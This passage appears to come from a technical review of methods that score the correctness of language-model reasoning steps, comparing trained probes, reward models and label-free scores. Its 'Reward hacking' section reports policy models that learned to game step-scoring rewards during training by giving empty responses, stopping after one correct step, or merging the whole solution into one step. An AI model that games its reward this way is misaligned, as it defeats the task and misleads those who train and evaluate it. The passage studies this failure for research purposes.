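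Those percentages overstate how well the label-free methods work, because a user without labels wouldn't know which of the eight scores to choose. Energy is the best of the eight on arithmetic and GSM8K but is close to guessing on Boolean expressions. The average of the eight scores achieves only 18%, 31% and 29% of CRV's margin.

The probability-based scores could probably be improved. Zhao and colleagues computed them only at the last token of each step, which is often punctuation or a line break, while the probes used the average over the whole step. The Boolean results are also imprecise because the test set is a fifth of the data and has around 50 errors, so each AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04.

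Even the best detector here would produce many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV flags 37% of the correct steps, and CoE-C, the best label-free score by this measure, flags 63%. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, both would catch 114 of the errors, but CRV would also flag about 3,700 correct steps and CoE-C about 6,300.

Attribution graphs would probably help an outlier detector very little. When Zhao and colleagues projected the graph statistics onto two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider cloud of correct ones, and some regions contained only correct steps. A detector that flagged the most unusual graphs would therefore tend to flag correct steps. Errors might stand out in other dimensions, but without labels a user wouldn't know which dimensions to use. The overlap fits Jeong and colleagues' finding that failed calculations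 closely resemble successful ones.

### ReProbe

ReProbe is a checker with fewer than 10 million parameters that works alongside a frozen language model. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) describes an early version called UHead. For each token, UHead takes the model's attention weights to the one to three preceding tokens and the logits of the most probable candidates. A small transformer processes these numbers, averages the result over the step and estimates whether the step is correct. UHead uses much of the same information as surprisal and entropy, so comparing it with them is a fairly direct test of what training adds.

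Ni and colleagues trained UHead on about 32,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote to 10,800 mathematics problems. They tested it on Qwen3-8B's solutions to three mathematics datasets (MATH, GSM8K and the undergraduate proofs in ProofNet), three kinds of planning problem (trips, meetings and calendars) and two sets of general questions (StrategyQA and ScienceQA). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps with access to the reference answers. The figures are average PR-AUCs.

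| Detector | Labelled training solutions | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | None | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Probability of the step (MaxProb) | None | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Math-Shepherd reward model, 7B | 440,000 | 0.311 | 0.536 | 0.451 |
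| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| UHead, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 32,000 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| UHead, labels from Qwen3-8B | 32,000 | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |

P(True) is the probability the model gives to a step being true when asked about it. Semantic entropy samples ten alternatives to each step and measures how much their meanings differ.

UHead matches or exceeds reward models up to 810 times its size, as Ni and colleagues say, but the largest reward models weren't the best. The two with 8 billion parameters scored 0.442 and 0.404 overall. UHead is somewhat worse than the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on mathematics and somewhat better on the other tasks. The size comparison also leaves out the 8-billion-parameter model whose internal signals UHead depends on, although that model has to run anyway to write the solution.

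Label-free scores do much worse than trained probes. Overall, MaxProb improves on guessing by 0.048 and the better UHead by 0.281, so MaxProb achieves about a sixth of UHead's improvement. On mathematics alone, semantic entropy also achieves about a sixth. The gap varies greatly with the metric. On CRV's arithmetic steps, energy achieves 62% of CRV's improvement over guessing by AUROC but only 16% by PR-AUC, because PR-AUC depends heavily on how many false alarms are among the steps ranked most suspicious.

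The comparison favours UHead in two ways. It was trained on the same language model's solutions, and its training labels were produced using the same instructions as the test labels. Under those instructions, the judge checks whether each step is relevant as well as logically correct, so a valid but redundant step may count as an error. Reward models trained on another definition of error and the label-free scores are both penalised for accepting such steps.

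The test labels are also imperfect. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human annotators' labels on 87% of a sample of steps. Only 18% of the ProofNet test steps count as wrong, so mislabeled steps could be nearly as common as wrong ones.

UHead seems to detect some errors that a text-based reward model misses. Ni and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on 200 labelled questions to combine UHead's score with that of a reward model trained on PRM800K. PR-AUC rose from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K.

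### Labels the model writes for itself

The two versions of UHead differ only in the source of their training labels, and labels from a stronger judge do not appear to improve the results. The version trained on Qwen3-8B's labels averages 0.559, while the one trained on labels from the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, averages 0.551, even though DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps. DeepSeek-R1's labels gave better results on five of the eight datasets, by at most 0.023, and Qwen3-8B's did on the other three, by up to 0.064 (on MATH).

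The mathematics results are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the Qwen-labelled version's scores under the DeepSeek-labelled version. One of the two tables must be wrong, but the average difference would still be small if the scores were swapped.

Ni and colleagues call training on the model's own labels "self-supervised", but the labels rely on ground-truth solutions. When Qwen3-8B judges its own steps, the prompt includes the solution, and the model writes an analysis that a second prompt converts into labels. Without the solution or the analysis, Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores 0.132 on its own mathematics, barely above the 0.129 from guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether the solution or the analysis makes the difference. The procedure as it stands requires an answer key, but a user who has one may not need a stronger model to label the steps.

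When an answer key is available, UHead beats MaxProb even with a fairly small set of labels. UHead scored 0.507 overall when trained on 6,000 solutions to 2,000 varied questions, and 0.461 when the 2,000 questions were similar to one another, compared with 0.326 for MaxProb. Labeling all 32,000 solutions with DeepSeek-R1 cost over $2,000.

The design of the detector matters more than the choice of judge. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) is the later version of this work. Its project page gives an overall PR-AUC of 0.604 for ReProbe, 0.580 for a version that scores single tokens and 0.509 for a linear probe. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but within this set the linear probe scores almost 0.1 lower than ReProbe. The measured accuracy loss of a label-free method therefore depends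 on which trained probe it is compared with.

### uPRM beside supervised reward models

uPRM trains a step scorer on a language model's own unlabelled verdicts, and its average F1 on ProcessBench is 48.4%. Among the reward models in the first section, this is about eight points behind the one trained on human step labels, but ahead of the two trained on sampled labels.

Sampled labels measure the chance of still reaching the right answer after a step, while ProcessBench and uPRM both assess the step itself, which makes uPRM's lead over sampled labels less surprising.

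But the eight-point gap doesn't measure the effect of labels alone, because uPRM starts from a general model with 14 billion parameters and the others start from a mathematics model with 7 billion. The extra size probably helps uPRM and the lack of specialised training probably hurts it, so the gap due to labels could be larger or smaller. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained sPRM with human labels on the same solutions and otherwise the same set-up. Its ProcessBench score would be the right comparison, but their main ProcessBench table compares uPRM only with the original model's verdicts. They concede that uPRM "may lag behind state-of-the-art supervised PRMs" at locating errors.

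All of these models score far below o1-mini, which reached 87.9% by writing out a critique, with no training specifically on this task. Using a stronger model to check the solution can make a much bigger difference than training with labels instead of without them.

ProcessBench requires a detector to identify the first faulty step, whereas the CRV and ReProbe results only show how well those methods rank steps. Training on labels can improve the ranking without making a detector better at finding the first error. In Alvarez and Baheri's tests, the linear probe and the student network both ranked steps better than entropy did but located the first error less often.

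### Errors that a detector predicts before the step exists

A classifier can beat guessing by measuring only how hard a problem is, without recognising any errors. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so such a classifier will, on average, give higher scores to wrong steps. Training on labels makes this more likely because it rewards any feature that correlates with errors.

One of CRV's control experiments gives a way to check. Zhao and colleagues computed the attribution graphs a second time at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step under test. These are the AUROCs:

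| Position of the graph | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the step | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |

On GSM8K, CRV ranks steps as well with a graph computed before the step is generated as it does with the later graph. On Boolean expressions and arithmetic, the earlier graph keeps 72% and 85% of the later graph's margin over guessing, respectively. The later graph scores worse on four of the nine comparisons, including both AUROC and PR-AUC for GSM8K, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as clearly and consistently better.

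A graph from before the step can't contain a wrong digit, but it can contain the beginnings of an error. In one of the paper's examples, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the faulty step, and the researchers traced it to an overactive multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer. So at least some of the features CRV uses can cause an error, rather than merely indicate a hard problem. But this case study doesn't show how much of CRV's accuracy comes from such features.

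The early signal can't replace checking, whatever it consists of. A score computed before the step would be the same whether the model went on to write "17 × 24 = 408" or "17 × 24 = 418".

CRV also kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues tested arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so it isn't only separating short expressions from long ones. But expressions of equal length can differ in difficulty, for example because one multiplies large numbers and another only adds small ones.

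The ReProbe experiments include a test that holds difficulty constant by having detectors choose among five or ten solutions to the same problem. Across the eight datasets, the DeepSeek-labelled UHead chose correctly 62.8% of the time and MaxProb 62.7%, compared with 59.8% for a single solution. UHead's large lead at ranking steps almost disappears in this test, partly because of trip planning, where choosing the solution with the fewest steps did better than either. Choosing a solution is also a different task from finding a faulty step, so the result is only weak evidence that UHead's step scores partly reflect difficulty. Comparing right and wrong steps that follow the same partial solution would be a better test.

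A detector could also use format as a shortcut, by learning whether steps that only restate an expression or steps that calculate tend to contain errors. Ordinary probes at layer 0 can hardly learn anything else, since their input encodes only which tokens occur, and they reached an AUROC of 0.56 on GSM8K. Format is less likely to explain CRV's 0.925 on arithmetic, because ordinary probes should also be able to distinguish restating from calculating, yet they reached only 0.54 there.

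### Transfer to new domains and models

Trained detectors may lose their advantage on problems unlike those in their training data. Zhao and colleagues trained CRV on each dataset in turn and tested it on the others. The figures are AUROCs.

| CRV's training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
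| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| None (best label-free score) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

In five of the six transfers, CRV falls below the best label-free score, and in two it is worse than guessing. Training CRV on all three datasets restores most of its accuracy, but that training includes labels from the test domain. GeoReason's student network had a similar problem on datasets left out of its training. An untrained score could therefore be the safer choice for a new kind of problem that has no labels.

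In ReProbe, by contrast, a trained probe beat MaxProb on planning tasks even though Ni and colleagues had trained it only on mathematics. The probe, UHead, reached a PR-AUC of 0.740 on trips, 0.802 on meetings and 0.786 on calendars when trained on DeepSeek's labels. MaxProb scored 0.578, 0.655 and 0.483 on the same tasks, and guessing scored 0.524, 0.588 and 0.486.

The difference may be partly due to the variety of the training problems. CRV was trained on narrow sets of expressions or on GSM8K alone, whereas UHead was trained on questions from a wide range of mathematics. When Ni and colleagues trained UHead on 2,000 varied questions instead of 2,000 similar ones, its average PR-AUC outside mathematics rose from 0.525 to 0.578.

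The planning scores may also overstate how well UHead finds individual errors. Qwen3-8B solves only 8.1% of the trip problems and 5.5% of the meeting problems, and about half or more of its planning steps count as wrong. A detector that recognises a failing plan and marks most of its steps as suspicious would score well without finding the first mistake. The scores on the general questions don't purely measure transfer, because Ni and colleagues used samples from ScienceQA and StrategyQA to choose which saved version of UHead to keep.

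Supervised reward models also vary in performance. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, trained for mathematics, scored 0.433 on trip planning and 0.532 on meeting planning, below both MaxProb and guessing. The best 7-billion-parameter reward models scored well above MaxProb on every planning task.

Label-free scores aren't fitted to training data, but their usefulness also varies by domain. MaxProb's PR-AUC is about twice that of guessing on ScienceQA (0.259 against 0.125) but no better than guessing on StrategyQA (0.114 against 0.116). Without labelled steps from a new subject, a user can't tell which case applies.

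Label-free scores are easier to move to another language model than UHead, because they need only the new model's probabilities or hidden states. UHead has to be retrained because its inputs are specific to one model, whereas a text-based reward model can check any model's solutions. The labels for retraining UHead can come from a different model. Ni and colleagues trained a UHead for Microsoft's Phi-4 on labels from Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 0.448 over the eight datasets, compared with 0.286 for MaxProb and 0.228 for guessing.

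## Using the scores to choose answers and to train models

uPRM locates first errors less well than the best supervised reward models, but few users need to know exactly where an error is. They more often use step scores to choose among several solutions, to decide when to try again, or as a reward in training. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a reward model can do these jobs well without locating errors perfectly. This is easier to believe for selection, where the scorer only has to rank a few finished solutions. In training, the model gets thousands of chances to find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons.

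### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem, a scorer rates each one, and the user keeps the solution with the highest score. uPRM scores each step, and Gadetsky and colleagues use the last step's score for the whole solution. Multiplying the scores of all the steps worked about as well. The two methods' average accuracies differed by at most one point on each of the four models they tried.

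One experiment compared ten reward models at choosing among eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for each problem in three mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.1% with uPRM and 60.0% with sPRM, its counterpart trained on human step labels. Always picking a correct solution when one existed would have given 69.1%.

Labels seem to make no difference here, but this test barely separates reward models that are good at finding errors from those that are poor at it. All ten reward models averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, a narrow range given that uPRM's result on one of the benchmarks had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across random seeds. The human-labelled reward model that led uPRM by eight points on ProcessBench averaged 60.4% here, only 0.3 points ahead. The choice of reward model can matter only on problems where the eight solutions include both right and wrong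 ones, and on about 31% of the problems no solution was right. The comparison also doesn't include the accuracy of a majority vote or a single answer, so it doesn't show how much any of the reward models helped.

uPRM's effect is clearer with weak models. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 14.6% with one answer, 24.7% with the best of eight, and 31.7% with a budget of 256. The gain over majority voting was as high as 6.9 points, but this came from a tree search, in which uPRM scores partial solutions and the model continues only the promising ones. Plain best-of-N beat voting by about 4.1 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two gains were 4.4 and 2.9 points. With larger models, majority voting was much harder to beat, and the tree search made results worse. The gains for small models also have limited practical value, because uPRM has 14 billion parameters. Anyone who can run it could instead have the chat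 model behind it answer the questions.

Choosing answers by simpler label-free scores can be less accurate than picking one at random. In *Look Before You Leap*, Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues (2026) chose among four solutions by average token log-probability or by CoE-C, the score that follows hidden states from layer to layer. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-8B was right 75.8% of the time with a single answer. Choosing by log-probability lowered this to 69.3% and choosing by CoE-C to 71.6%, while a majority vote raised it to 80.3%. Each competition has only 30 problems, but both scores lowered accuracy and voting raised it for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

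### Sampling again until the score is high enough

Best-of-N generates as many solutions for easy problems as for hard ones. Ruan and colleagues instead generate one solution, hide most of it, and compute the BMC score from how well the model rebuilds the hidden part. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold they tuned with outcome labels, they accept the solution. Otherwise they generate another, up to a limit of ten. If none passes, they keep the one with the highest score.

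The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly, with the average number of solutions per problem in brackets.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | One solution | 70.5 | 24.4 | 83.2 | 24.8 |
| LLaDA | Resampling with BMC | 79.5 (3.3) | 27.6 (5.8) | 87.2 (3.2) | 26.1 (3.8) |
| LLaDA | Majority vote of ten | 79.4 | 28.2 | 88.7 | 27.9 |
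| Dream | One solution | 72.0 | 22.4 | 74.7 | 22.3 |
| Dream | Resampling with BMC | 72.9 (2.2) | 22.6 (5.4) | 81.0 (2.9) | 27.9 (5.7) |
| Dream | Majority vote of ten | 72.5 | 20.4 | 80.6 | 29.7 |

With LLaDA, resampling does about as well on GSM8K as a vote over ten solutions while generating a third as many, and it does slightly worse on the other benchmarks. It needs fewer solutions because it stops early on easy problems. If solutions to every GSM8K problem were equally likely to pass, the reported acceptance rates would imply about 1.5 solutions per problem. The actual average was 3.3, so some problems must have taken most of the ten allowed attempts.

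Dream gains almost nothing in mathematics. Its repeated samples are often nearly identical, so if one answer is wrong, there is often no correct one for a detector to choose. Dream gains 6.3 points on ARC-Challenge, but little of this gain can be due to BMC, because choosing the most confident of three solutions raised accuracy by 5.7 points and voting among three raised it by 5.9.

More candidates don't always help. When Ruan and colleagues chose LLaDA's solution with the highest BMC score on ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 86.3% with three candidates and 85.2% with ten. The difference is small and may be noise, but we would expect a drop like this from an imperfect score. Each extra candidate is another chance to draw a wrong solution that the model rebuilds easily, and choosing the highest score favours such solutions.

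Kingetsu and colleagues apply the same idea to short pieces of text. While writing a solution, the model drafts four continuations of ten tokens each. A gate computes CoE-C for the drafts and accepts the longest opening stretch whose score passes a threshold. They set the threshold from the spread of scores on 50 unlabelled prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B on 100 GSM8K problems, the method was 85.5% accurate, compared with 74.4% for a single answer and 81.3% for a vote among four answers.

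It is odd that the gate helps so much, because using the same score to choose among four finished solutions gave 74.5%, no better than a single answer. The score may be more informative about short drafts than about whole solutions, or the gate may help only by changing how the model samples. Accepting drafts at random, at the same rate as the gate does, would help separate these explanations.

### Training on step scores

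In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring solutions more likely. The usual reward for mathematics is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it requires outcome labels. Gadetsky and colleagues replaced it with uPRM's step scores, using PURE, an existing training method that values a solution at roughly its lowest step score. Adding up the scores instead would encourage the model to pad its solutions, since twenty trivial steps scored 0.9 would total more than five good steps scored 1.

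They trained three Qwen2.5 models on the harder problems in MATH, with three random seeds for each reward. Some runs also used correct final answers for 10% of the problems. The figures are average accuracies (%) over the three benchmarks from the best-of-eight test.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| sPRM | collapsed | collapsed | 45.8* |
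| sPRM and 10% final answers | 47.2* | collapsed | 46.5* |
| uPRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| uPRM and 10% final answers | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

\* Measured at the last usable checkpoint, because at least one run collapsed later.

uPRM gives higher averages than correct final answers on all three models, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Step scores carry more information than a single mark per solution, which may explain part of this. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, for example, the final-answer reward can't tell a near miss from nonsense. But sPRM also beat final answers on the 1.5-billion-parameter model before it collapsed, so the advantage isn't specific to label-free scores. All the models, including uPRM itself, belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the results may be different elsewhere.

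### Reward hacking

The collapses in the table are cases of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score highly without doing the task. With sPRM as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within the first 50 of 532 training iterations, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around iteration 30. The models started giving empty or nearly empty responses, which received an sPRM reward of about 0.65. Later in training, the models in some runs switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt instead of answering the question.

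With uPRM as the reward, both mathematics models finished training without signs of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B did learn to hack uPRM, but only around iteration 100 and in a different way, by writing one correct step and stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it explained only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and received a reward of 0.99.

A perfect step checker would have the same weakness, because the step is valid and a one-step solution has no other steps that could lower its value. Requiring a final answer would fix this, and a program can check that an answer is present without knowing whether it is right. This rule would also block sPRM's empty responses. Adding correct final answers for 10% of the problems didn't reliably delay hacking, and with sPRM on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier.

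Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether uPRM is more robust because its verdicts differ from the human labels or because it was trained by reinforcement learning, while sPRM had ordinary supervised training. They trained a third scorer in the same way as sPRM, but on uPRM's verdicts instead of the human labels. When they used this scorer to train Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses didn't appear. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the scorer's labels rather than its training method.

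This experiment used only one policy model, and it doesn't show which property of uPRM's verdicts matters. An empty response is also unlike any ordinary solution, so the difference may come from how each scorer judges unfamiliar input rather than from anything general about human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues say the exact cause of the robustness is still an open question.

Training with the third scorer also led to a collapse. Qwen2.5-7B learned to put its whole solution into one long step, so the scorer was checking whole solutions instead of individual steps. This is harder to notice than the other collapses, where response length drops sharply. In the published example, the long step reaches the right answer.

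### How training can reinforce confident mistakes

uPRM stays fixed while another model trains on its scores. In other methods, a model's own confidence is the reward, so the reward changes along with the model. Suppose the reward for an answer y is log p(y), the log of the model's own probability for it. An idealised update multiplies each probability by e to the power of η times the reward, where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

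p′(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(η log p(y)) = p(y)^(1+η)

With η = 1, every update squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them, which never changes their ranking. If a wrong answer starts at 50%, the right one at 40% and a third at 10%, then after four updates the wrong answer has 97% and the right one less than 3%.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose the right answer starts at 0.5 on 60% of problems, ahead of a wrong one at 0.4, and that these two values are swapped on the other 40%. Accuracy is 46% at first and almost 60% after four updates, although the model's most probable answer hasn't changed on any problem. A majority vote over many samples would have scored 60% from the start. The model now gives its wrong answers on the other 40% a probability close to 1, and its confidence is no more useful for finding these errors than it was before.

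*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) finds that a range of methods that reward a model with its own signals amplify the preferences the model already has. This helps when the model's initial confidence matches correctness. With longer training, all of the methods collapsed, whatever their settings.

The calculation above predicts that accuracy levels off at 60%, not that it collapses. It treats each problem separately, but training a real model on one problem also changes its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to this coupling, and reports that the collapse gets worse with more training problems and with a more uncertain starting model. In label-free training, removing a direction of change that the problems share prevented the collapse, and restoring it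 brought the collapse back. But in one network the paper describes, removing the shared direction moved the instability to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

### Training on self-generated verdicts

Training on a model's verdicts has a similar limit. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies. A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. The researchers kept a solution as a good example if its share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold, kept it as a bad example if its share of "incorrect" verdicts reached the same threshold, and otherwise discarded it. They then trained the model to prefer the good examples to the bad.

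They also tried a version in which the model revises a rejected solution and, if it accepts the revision, learns from the pair. For comparison, they trained on verdicts from a program that knew the right solutions. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts, best threshold | Own verdicts with revision | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
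| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With revision, the largest model's own verdicts produce 87% of the gain that known solutions produce. The figure is 72% for the middle model and zero for the smallest. This comparison slightly favours the models' own verdicts, because the runs with known solutions seem not to have included revision.

Repeating the procedure gave smaller and smaller gains. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% accuracy after a second round. A third round raised this to 44.1% at one of the four thresholds and lowered it at the other three. A user without labels wouldn't know which threshold to choose or when to stop. A final round with known solutions raised accuracy to 52.6%.

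Qi and colleagues found that training on self-generated verdicts improved accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. This would be expected if training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Raising the threshold can remove inconsistent verdicts, but it keeps any mistake that the model marks as correct every time. The gains were much smaller on more varied mathematics and science prompts, many without a checkable answer. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and lost 0.2 on GSM8K.

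### Bringing outcome labels back

BMC could reinforce stable mistakes in the same way, so Ruan and colleagues pay the reward only when the final answer is correct. For a correct solution with BMC score S, it is

r = 1.5 + αS

where α rises from 0.5 to 1 during training. A wrong solution gets 0 even if the model rebuilds it perfectly. At the end of training, a correct solution with a BMC score of 0.9 earns 2.4 and one with a score of 0.5 earns 2.0.

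LLaDA trained with this reward solved 40.2% of MATH problems when writing 256 tokens, compared with 35.8% for a reward that only checks the answer. On GSM8K, the figures were 85.4% and 82.9%, but on GPQA the answer-only reward did slightly better (35.0% against 33.5%). Adding BMC to outcome labels therefore seems to help in mathematics. The comparison doesn't show that BMC could replace those labels, because both rewards need the correct answer to every training problem.

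Outcome labels don't fully prevent overconfidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence follows from the training objective. A model can maximise its expected accuracy by putting all its probability on one correct solution, and the objective doesn't reward it for remaining uncertain. This leads to confident mistakes on unfamiliar problems. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that training on correct answers can also reinforce some wrong reasoning paths, and that these errors accumulate and make the model's solutions less varied. It proposes a larger penalty for wrong solutions in which the model has become overconfident.

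*ConfClip* (2025) builds such a penalty into the reward. If s is the model's confidence in a solution, the reward is s when the answer is correct and −s when it is wrong. This can backfire on hard problems, because many training methods compare each solution with the average for its group. If both solutions in a group are wrong, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, the average reward is −0.6. The less confident solution is then 0.3 above average, so training makes it more likely. *ConfClip* therefore limits the reward to a fixed range. Both remedies require knowing which answers are wrong, so a user without outcome labels can't use either.
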